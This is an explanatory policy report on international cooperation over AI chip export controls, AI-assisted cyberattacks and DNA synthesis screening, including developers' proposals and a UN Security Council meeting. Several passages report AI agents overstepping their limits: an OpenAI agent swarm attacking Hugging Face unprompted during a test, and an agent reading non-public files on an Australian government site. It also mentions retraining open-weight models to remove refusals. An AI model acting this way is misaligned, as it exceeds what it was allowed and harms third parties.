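# International cooperation on AI chip supply chains, cyberattacks and biological threats

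## What are the three problems, and what can cooperation between states mean?

Powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models raise three problems that cross national borders. The first is the supply of chips. A handful of firms in a few countries make the processors the models depend on, and governments disagree about who should be able to buy them. The second is cyberattacks, because a model that can find flaws in software can help an attacker as well as a defender. The third is biological weapons, since models can now give detailed scientific and laboratory advice. Several leading AI developers argue that no country can deal with any of these problems alone. But most of their chip proposals aim to keep advanced hardware out of China, whereas defence against cyberattacks and engineered disease works better if China takes part.

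### Frontier models and open-weight models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers that store what it learned in training and determine how it turns an input into an answer. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, even though developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

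Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. This lets them watch for misuse, close an account, or change the model for everybody at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China have published such models, and so have Meta and OpenAI in the United States. Publishing the weights lets researchers study the model, small companies adapt it to neglected languages, and hospitals run it without sending patient data to anyone else.

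Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that copies remain on private disks and other sites. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model on new examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. Licence terms give developers only weak control over how a model is used. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

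Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent tests. If that holds, governments have less than a year to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model before people everywhere can download a model with a similar ability.

### The path of an AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. Manufacturers usually sell it in servers that hold several.

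An AI chip starts as a design. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a survey by a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, lists four leading American designers, of which Nvidia is the best known. Nvidia's design is a set of files. Making the chip requires chipmaking equipment, above all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only firm that supplies these machines. Each costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to the research group MacroPolo.

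The next step is fabrication. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses such machines to make logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. According to Epoch AI, it does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Logic dies also need memory that can feed them data fast enough. SK Hynix, in South Korea, is a leading maker of this high-bandwidth memory, and its only large competitors are Samsung, also South Korean, and Micron, an American firm. Packaging then joins logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC leads in packaging too, so this step also depends on Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies leave fabrication roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and are packaged about eight weeks before it ships.

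The chip ends up in a data centre, a building full of networked servers with the power and cooling to run them. Some companies both design AI chips and operate the data centres that use them. Google, in the United States, installs most of the AI chips it designs in its own data centres.

A shortage at any step delays every step after it. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory replaced it later in 2025. Governments can deliberately cause similar delays because several of these steps are chokepoints, which only one or a few firms or countries can perform. They can do this through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or buyers.

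### Why one software flaw reaches every country

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker could use. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. A patch is a software change that removes or reduces the weakness. Defenders are worst off against what NCSC New Zealand's *Rarangi kupu Glossary* lists as a zero-day vulnerability, one that has no patch yet.

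Programmers usually assemble products from existing components, many of them free, so a flaw in a popular component turns up in thousands of products at once, in every country where people use them. The standard example is Log4j, a small free program that records what a system is doing, which developers had built into thousands of other software packages. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) starts its timeline on 24 November 2021, when a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, in China, reported a serious vulnerability to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supports Log4j. Someone else disclosed the flaw before the foundation could offer the public a patch, which set off a race between attackers and defenders.

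Defenders had no list of who used Log4j, so every organisation had to search its own systems. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the work. The harm seems to have been less than many experts predicted, and as of July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that used the flaw. The board also found that nobody had authoritative data on how often attackers had exploited the flaw, and it expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in systems for a decade or longer.

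### From a design to an organism

A DNA synthesis company makes DNA to order. A customer, usually a laboratory, sends a genetic sequence as a string of letters, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. This saves researchers weeks of work, and most orders are harmless.

The service matters because an AI model produces information, such as a sequence, a protein design or a set of laboratory instructions. Information cannot infect anyone, so someone still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-generated designs often fail to work as intended until people have tested them in the real world. Experts disagree about how high these barriers remain. Models can help with troubleshooting as well as design, and some AI systems can already operate laboratory equipment.

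Still, governments and companies can intervene at the physical step even if a model's own safeguards fail. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes synthesis companies as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge and biological capability. These companies can check orders and customers before making and shipping genetic material, a practice known as synthesis screening. Benchtop machines weaken this safeguard by letting laboratories make their own DNA, though ChinaTalk judges that the machines cannot yet simply print a pathogen.

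### The weakest link and the security dilemma

Two ideas from the study of security explain much of the disagreement about who needs to take part.

In a weakest-link problem, everyone is only as well protected as the least protected participant. If one tenant props open the street door of a block of flats, a burglar can reach every landing, even if the other tenants always shut it. DNA synthesis is a weakest-link problem because a customer whom a careful company turns away can try a careless one abroad. China has about 34% of the world's synthesis providers by ChinaTalk's count, so a rule that covered only American companies would leave a good part of the market open.

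Partial protection still helps. ChinaTalk expects an American rule to reduce the risk even without China, and the burglar in the example still has to find the open door. Cyber defence only partly fits the pattern. An organisation that installs a patch is safer whatever its neighbours do, but attackers can take over badly protected home and office devices in one country and use them to attack targets in another while hiding the attack's origin. For chip restrictions, the weak links are any countries from which a buyer can resell the goods.

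In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Something similar happens when a family buys a heavy vehicle to protect the people inside. Other families see that their small cars would fare badly in a collision with it, so they buy heavy vehicles too, and everyone ends up spending more without making the roads safer.

Cyber defence is especially easy to mistake for preparation to attack, because people search for vulnerabilities both to fix them and to break in. After Log4j, the Cyber Safety Review Board worried that Chinese law on reporting vulnerabilities might give the Chinese government knowledge of serious flaws before anyone had patched them. A government could want that knowledge only to protect its own networks, but other governments cannot see its motive and have to plan for a possible attack. Similarly, a state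 that withholds chips may intend only to protect itself, but the state denied them sees an attempt to hold it back and gains a reason to build its own supply.

### Four forms of cooperation

"Cooperation" can mean anything from a shared numbering system to a treaty with inspectors, and proposals often leave open which they intend.

Of the forms of cooperation, common technical standards require the least of states. A standard is an agreed way of doing or describing something. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures register, for example, gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that engineers in different countries can be sure they are fixing the same one. Rivals can adopt a standard without trusting each other. But a standard has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and a company that ignores it risks little beyond its reputation and some customers. Governments can write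 a standard into law, but each can enforce it only within its own jurisdiction. There is no common standard for releasing open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can release, with minimal testing, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

A coalition is a group of states that share a technology or set rules among themselves and limit what outsiders receive. It has real power over its members, who lose access if they break the rules, and some power over outsiders, because it can refuse to sell to them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a strong version, in which a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would train frontier models together. Access to advanced chips would be a main reason to join. A coalition cannot command outsiders, who may buy through intermediaries or develop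 substitutes, and its power lasts only as long as its members own something that others cannot get elsewhere.

A two-country arrangement is quicker to reach and easier to confine to one narrow subject, because only two governments have to agree. No court or inspectorate has authority over them, so each side's sanction is to stop complying when the other does. That requires verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. ChinaTalk distinguishes contingent cooperation, in which a side that keeps its promise while the other cheats ends up weaker, from demonstrated cooperation, in which each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows evidence of it. Limits on weapons are contingent. Synthesis screening, on this argument, could be demonstrated cooperation, because neither the United States nor China gains from a pandemic. Even if both countries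 kept their agreement perfectly, it would not bind suppliers in third countries.

A treaty open to all states can impose legal duties on its members and set up a body to carry out inspections, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites. The Biological Weapons Convention is also open to all states, but it has no inspectorate to help enforce it. A treaty does not bind states that stay out, and any penalty for a member that cheats depends on what the other members are willing to do.

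Belfield tries to fix that weakness by using access to chips as leverage, as the coalition does. An international AI agency would certify each country's rules for frontier models, and only countries with certified rules could import advanced chips. The argument relies on the small number of suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, whereas each item on the international control list for dual-use nuclear goods has between six and 59. Belfield accepts that such institutions could take decades to build, and that the case for them would be much weaker if AI progress stopped depending on ever larger amounts of computing power. The offer of chips can also reward compliance only if the supplier states are willing to sell to any country that complies, and selling to China on those terms would reverse the purpose of most current chip proposals.

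How far each form can help also depends on what a government would have to stop, or let through, at its border.

| Problem | What crosses the border | Who would have to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Control of AI chips | Goods: finished chips, memory and chipmaking equipment | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, plus countries through which buyers could resell chips |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Code: shared software, exploits, patches and downloadable model weights | Software maintainers, AI developers and cyber agencies wherever people use the same software, China included |
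| AI-assisted biological weapons | Biological material: synthetic DNA and RNA, and any disease that spreads from its misuse | Every country with DNA synthesis companies, the United States and China among them |

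## What do AI developers ask governments to do together, and why?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has made the most detailed requests, especially in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wants democracies to keep advanced chips away from China. He also wants agreements, open to every country including China, on biological weapons, model testing and reporting serious incidents. Other developers support some of these proposals and oppose others, often where their commercial interests differ from Anthropic's.

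### From the Paris summit to a coalition of democracies

In February 2025, after governments and companies met at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement calling the summit a missed opportunity. The company wanted democracies to stay ahead in AI and to focus far more on the supply chain, by which it meant chips, chipmaking equipment and cybersecurity. It also wanted governments to make developers disclose their safety plans, and to help measure how far models could assist with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Each government would do this for the developers on its own territory, so at this stage Anthropic was mostly asking states to take similar steps separately.

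Sixteen months later, Amodei asked for much more in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He argued that one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow. He proposed rules for the United States modelled on those for aviation. An approved outside body would test every model above a certain size for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to guard their model weights against theft and report serious incidents promptly.

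For the rest of the world he proposed a coalition of democracies that would adopt compatible rules. It would work as follows:

- Members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and together deny them to adversaries.
- Members align their rules on cyber, biological and autonomy risks. Their police and intelligence services also cooperate against misuse, such as a terrorist group's attempt to build a biological weapon with AI.
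- Members help defend one another, with AI-led cyberdefence and shared intelligence among other things, and renounce the use of AI for repression at home.
- Countries outside join when they are ready to meet the coalition's standards. The benefits of membership, chips above all, give them a reason to do so.

Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The plan closely resembles the partnership Belfield proposed in 2024. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed a similar framework, "Chips for Peace", in which the United States and its allies would start by regulating their own frontier developers.

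Amodei would ideally like every country to join the coalition eventually, but the conditions of entry are political as well as technical. A country with excellent controls on synthetic DNA would still be excluded if it ran a large AI-driven surveillance system. Amodei does not say who would judge such cases. If some states never qualify, he wants the coalition to be strong enough to contain and outcompete them.

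He wants to deny chips to adversaries mainly because of the power AI could give them. He expects AI soon to match "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which a government could put to work on weapons, intelligence or science. On this view, a state three years behind in AI would be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. In a paper on how the contest with China might stand in 2028, Anthropic similarly argues that democracies already have a large lead in computing power, partly because of export controls, and should not squander it.

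### Requests to slow down together

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of American frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to the policy researchers Fist and Khan, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI models to build better ones. They asked for the ability to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it. The letter, as quoted by Reece (2026), describes this as "the option to buy time" for security measures and oversight. Between rivals, this option is of little use unless each can verify that the other has slowed down too.

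Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic signed the letter, as thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, and OpenAI's official account posted a message supporting it. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment (making a model behave as its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes him as hoping that international coordination would become a top priority for governments.

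Pachocki also gave what he considered the best argument against slowing down, which is that defenders will need powerful models to secure infrastructure and to stop other AI systems that have gone wrong. He accepts that need but says it must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026). An agreement that delayed dangerous models could also delay the tools defenders use to find and fix software flaws.

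A few days later, Amodei (2026) called for the slowdown itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs built on an AI model that carry out many steps on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, though nobody had told them to. The economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take control of machines across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His fear rests on a guess about how quickly such agents will improve.

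His plan has three steps. Developers would first give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

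NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that in the same essay Amodei urged policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to crack down on smuggling, and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, which passes on some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. He wanted democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". The requests fit together if a large lead leaves room for a slowdown, since a country two years ahead could spend one year on safety and still be in front.

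Amodei has kept to this combination since. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he describes the last step as coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". By then he was backing three chip bills in Congress, which thezvi names in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

Anthropic committed to using outside evaluators in September, and OpenAI followed. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some. But thezvi, who supports the idea, judges that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If a company that volunteers for inspection finds it this difficult, a government is likely to resist foreign inspectors much more strongly.

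### What the developers told the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the United Nations Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Speakers included Amodei; Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face; and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he also wanted a fast and accurate system for reporting AI incidents. His most concrete request, on cyber defence, was for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other about new vulnerabilities.

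dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with "narrow" agreements that every member state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common global standards for testing models and for evaluation methods that keep up with AI progress. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have already promised not to develop such weapons by any means, so for them the new ban would matter only if it added duties that the convention lacks, such as testing models before release.

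These outlets report no requests about chips. The setting may explain this, since China, as a permanent member of the council, can veto its resolutions.

Bengio asked for more than the executives did. He called for a shared definition of an AI incident, because countries could not compare their reports without one, and for international agreements on technology that makes AI safe by design. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that he also called for frontier AI licensing, which would require developers to get permission in advance.

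The governments were divided. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and that his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. The United States refused to consider a global regulator. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, wanted international bodies only to share best practices so that each country could build its own expertise. President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

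So the US government, which has authority over the leading American developers, turned down much of what they were asking for. It might still accept incident reports and shared test methods as best practice, but it would not accept binding standards.

### Where other developers part from Anthropic

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the September essay. But supporting the idea of pacing commits a company to little, and the companies differ more on specific proposals.

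Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also wants to keep export controls on advanced chips. But he wants legal protection for distillation, which Amodei wants to stop when Chinese companies do it without permission. Platformer, a newsletter critical of Zuckerberg, points out that both positions suit Meta, because chip controls hold back the Chinese companies whose open-weight models compete with Meta's, and distillation lets Meta learn from the models of Anthropic and OpenAI.

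Delangue told the Security Council that the biggest risk was an imbalance of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everybody else. He recommended open models and warned against making decisions out of fear. He had an example from Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to help defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools came with more restrictions. In that case, safeguards meant to hinder attackers hindered a defender, and an American company turned to a model that a more successful chip policy might have made less capable.

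### The case for joint action, premise by premise

The argument behind most of these requests has four premises:

1. The harm crosses borders, so a country cannot protect itself by regulating only its own companies.
2. The least protected participant sets the level of safety for everyone else.
3. A company or state that holds back alone loses ground to those that do not.
4. Compatible rules cost companies less than a separate set of rules in each country.

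The argument is most convincing for biology. An epidemic would spread across borders regardless of the rules in the country where it began, and DNA synthesis is a weakest-link problem. Amodei adds in a footnote to the June essay that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because the attacker has a strong advantage over the defender. That makes prevention more valuable, but a careless country can undo it. The fear of falling behind rivals also matters less in biology. A synthesis company that checks its customers may lose some orders to one that does not, but a state that bars people from designing pathogens with AI gives up nothing it could admit to wanting. Common rules would also save some money for synthesis companies with customers in several countries.

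The harm from cyberattacks crosses borders. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read files that were not public. Australian law could not have governed how an American company ran that agent. The weakest-link premise only partly fits the defence of computer systems, but it fits the models better, since an attacker can pick the capable model with the fewest safeguards. A developer that acts alone in restricting its models can also lose out, as Delangue's story suggests, because defenders may take their business elsewhere, and attackers may switch too. Compatible rules have an obvious appeal because a developer usually sells the same model in many countries.

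The argument for chip controls is different because a chip does no harm by crossing a border. Amodei worries instead about the power its buyer gains. The weakest-link premise still applies to the controls, since a single supplier state can defeat them by selling chipmaking equipment to China. A state that refuses to sell while another continues also loses the trade without denying China much. These are good reasons for supplier states to act together, but not for them to include China.

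### Who gains from the proposals?

Critics point out that the people making these requests stand to profit from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to go public. He also objects to letting the industry police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* calls the likely result a cartel, because only established companies can afford heavy regulation. The magazine also alleges that METR, which Amodei names as a suitable evaluator, has ties to Anthropic through one of its funders. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

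The companies' behaviour has given critics further grounds for criticism. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace. This is weak evidence of bad faith, since Amodei had said that pacing meant taking enough time over safety, not halting progress. But it does show how hard it would be for an outsider to tell whether a company was pacing itself.

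Amodei answers part of this charge. His testing rules would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, so most small companies would never be subject to them. He also says that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, and he wants the government to be able to block Anthropic's own releases. But a newcomer trying to compete at the frontier would still cross the threshold, and would have less money and fewer staff for compliance than established developers.

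Anthropic would bear some of the cost of mandatory tests and resident evaluators, but almost none of the cost of denying chips to China. That cost falls on the companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, while Anthropic's Chinese competitors would be worse off. Anthropic's support is therefore weak evidence for chip controls, though the case for them may still be right. Requests for common tests and incident reports have better independent support, because Bengio, who does not run one of these AI companies, asks for much the same and also for licensing.

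### Is the race a choice?

Bengio disputed the premise about losing ground. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as telling the council that "the race is not a law of nature" and that the companies had chosen it. Altman partly agreed, saying that OpenAI did not believe it was locked in a race that would prevent it from slowing down, and that it had slowed down on its own before. Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as safety required, whatever others did.

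If AI developers mean what they ask of governments, any one of them can act before a treaty exists. *America First*, in the newsletter mtslive, applies the same reasoning to states. If only the United States can produce a frontier model, it could slow down without waiting for China. People who stress both China's backwardness and the danger of being overtaken by it need to explain how the two claims fit together.

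How much ground a pause would lose depends on the size of the lead. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and Chinese companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models. On those figures, it seems the lead would survive a pause of a few months but not one of two years. The risk of losing ground is therefore no reason to delay a short slowdown until others agree, though it is a stronger argument against a long one.

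How people have used the argument is also a reason to be wary of it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology executives spent years promoting the idea of a race with China. The investor Marc Andreessen used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. Amodei now uses the same rivalry to argue for tighter chip controls alongside regulation.

### Can a coalition of democracies deal with a global risk?

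The Toda Peace Institute accepts Amodei's account of the danger but concludes that, if the risks are as large and global as he believes, an alliance of democracies cannot contain them. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verification, and the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set the standards for testing and reporting. A body with a wider membership than any one coalition would have the power to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

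The Decoder, a publication that covers AI, describes the June essay as Cold War logic. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, responded to the September essay by accusing Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI development and shut the country out of global governance.

Amodei defends the coalition as a first step. Governments that already trust one another can agree on rules sooner than 193 UN members can, and the September plan added talks with authoritarian states. The United States showed the weakness of the UN alternative when it rejected a global regulatory scheme outright at the Security Council. But a coalition that starts by denying chips to China gives China a reason to distrust its later proposals.

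### When may rival companies agree with each other?

Amodei would like companies to set common standards voluntarily while legislation is on its way, because passing laws takes time, as he says in a quote in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. American competition law is an obstacle to some of this. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that agree to hold back a product are restricting supply, as a cartel does, even if their motive is safety.

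A good motive does not reliably protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The legal risk depends on how directly an agreement affects what companies sell and when. Rivals can warn each other about a software flaw, or use the same test for biological risk, and still compete on everything else, but agreeing on a maximum speed of development would restrict that competition.

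Uncertainty about antitrust law may discourage even harmless cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working together on safety would attract antitrust scrutiny, and notes that Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on what they permit. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that policymakers should protect such cooperation more clearly. Its author considers a coordinated pause the hardest case. One leading developer has said publicly that it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same, which comes close to inviting them to make an agreement.

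Regulation would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If a law required every frontier developer to pass the same test or observe the same limit, none would need an agreement with its competitors. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to set the pace. An exemption from American antitrust law would be narrower and perhaps quicker to pass, but a developer that sells its model in Europe must also obey European competition rules. Even a safety agreement between American companies could therefore need the consent of more than one government.

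## Why does controlling AI chips take several countries?

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but American law alone cannot stop a determined buyer from getting those chips or the means of making them. Firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan carry out production steps that American firms cannot fully replace, or sell machines that compete with American ones. A government that wants to deny chips to China therefore needs other governments to block sales too.

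### What a buyer could use instead

How much power a chokepoint gives its owner depends on what a customer could use instead, and how soon.

A chipmaker that cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines must use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones. With the best of these, immersion machines that print through a thin layer of water, a factory can still make fairly advanced chips if it prints each fine layer in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, uses ASML and Nikon immersion machines to make 7-nanometre chips. Those are about three generations behind TSMC's newest. In spring 2026 China still had no domestic machine proven to do this work in volume. ASML took about two decades to take EUV from research to product. A follower who knows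 that the method works may need less time, but probably still years.

TSMC's main rivals in advanced fabrication are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. Engineers fit each chip design to one company's manufacturing process, so moving a design to a rival usually takes a year or more of redesign. A new factory takes several years to build.

Suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are easier to replace, in principle. A chip designer that loses SK Hynix as a supplier can go to Samsung or Micron and test the new memory with its chip within months. But when memory is the bottleneck, as it was in late 2025, Samsung and Micron have little to spare for a new customer.

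Japanese firms make most of the world's photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on, and Tokyo Electron makes most of the machines that apply it. During a dispute with South Korea in 2019, Japan tightened its export controls on photoresist and two other materials that South Korean chipmakers needed. Within months, Samsung was getting some photoresist from a Japanese firm's joint venture in Belgium, and South Korean companies were starting to replace Japanese hydrogen fluoride, a chemical used to etch and clean silicon. Materials seem easier to replace than machines, at least for a buyer that can turn to other friendly countries for supplies.

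Chip designs already have substitutes on the market. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes new controls. These counts don't measure how much computing each chip can do, and Huawei still needs a factory to make the chips. Design software is harder to replace. Synopsys, Cadence and a division of Siemens supply most of it, largely from the United States. Old copies still work, but designers need updates to use a factory's newest process.

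### One refusal or three?

A country can stop production on its own by refusing to sell an input that only it supplies, but if three countries sell versions of the same input, all three have to refuse.

Suppose three supplier states each independently have a 0.8 probability of maintaining an export control. If they sell substitutes for one another, the control works only if all three maintain it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. If the buyer needs something from all three, the control fails only if all three drop it, so it works with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.992. Most of the diplomatic effort goes into cases where the suppliers sell substitutes.

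| What the buyer wants | Where the main suppliers are | Who has to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Netherlands | The Netherlands alone |
| Immersion DUV machines | Netherlands, Japan | Both |
| Machines that deposit and etch thin layers | United States, Japan | Both, at least |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | Both |
| Fabrication of the most advanced logic dies | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | All three |

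In reality, the states watch one another. Even if each still has a 0.8 probability of keeping its controls, the probability that all three do could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if they always make the same choice, perhaps because they all respond to the same American pressure, and 0.4 if no two ever drop their controls at the same time. One state's decision can also change how likely the next is to keep its controls, since one state's controls achieve little alone.

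The example also assumes that a state either enforces a control fully or abandons it, but a state may refuse to sell new machines and keep repairing old ones. It also covers only one decision, while governments face the question again after every election.

### From a list to a penalty

In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls on AI chips. They work in four steps:

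1. BIS lists the goods. Each entry has a code and a technical definition. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090.
2. It decides which sales need a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that, until November 2026, exporters needed one to send these chips to about 40 countries, or to any company based in China or another restricted country, wherever the delivery went. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named firms that face extra restrictions. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and SMIC since 2020.
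3. The exporter applies, naming the goods, the buyer and the intended use. Officials may judge the application case by case or start from a presumption of denial, which few applicants overcome.
4. A company that ships without a licence can face a fine of up to twice the value of the sale and lose the right to export American goods. People who break the law on purpose can go to prison for up to 20 years.

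A seller's liability depends largely on what it knew about the buyer. It cannot avoid liability by failing to ask, because the law expects it to follow up on signs that a buyer is hiding something.

### How American law follows a product abroad

The foreign direct product rule can bring a chip under US law even if it goes from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China without entering the United States. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes the rule as extending American controls to certain foreign-made goods that incorporate US technology. The rule can also cover goods with no American parts if the factory used American software or machines to make them, as practically every advanced chip factory does.

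Huawei designed its own chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan using American tools. In 2020 the US extended its export controls to such chips, so TSMC needed a US licence to ship them to Huawei, and it stopped taking Huawei's orders. American officials had no authority inside Taiwan, but TSMC complied because it relied on American tools, software and customers, and risked losing access to them.

Allied governments resent this because a foreign legislature decides what their companies may sell, and their companies bear the cost. But the controls depend on allied help. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, much of it done by Dutch and Japanese engineers. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, American toolmakers such as Lam and Applied Materials could not service machines in China's advanced factories as of June 2026, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could.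 Allied companies also hold the customer records that show who is really using a chip. And they can replace American firms that withdraw, so a Chinese factory that cannot buy an etching machine from Lam may buy one from Tokyo Electron.

Over time, foreign companies can also remove the American content that brings them under US law. After a 1998 law put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, foreign manufacturers built satellites without American parts and advertised them that way. This is harder in chipmaking, because ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego and would need years to replace them. But each new use of the rule gives companies another reason to try to remove their American content.

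### Allied alignment and the diffusion rule

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It also barred Americans from helping China's most advanced factories. Dutch and Japanese firms could still sell competing equipment, so the United States spent the following months persuading their governments to restrict it too. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so for its more advanced immersion lithography machines that September. Chinese chipmakers stocked up on equipment before these rules took effect.

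The United States continued to tighten its own rules first, about once a year, and gave its allies time to follow. ChinaTalk notes that the updates stopped after December 2024, by which time many people in Washington thought the allies had taken too long.

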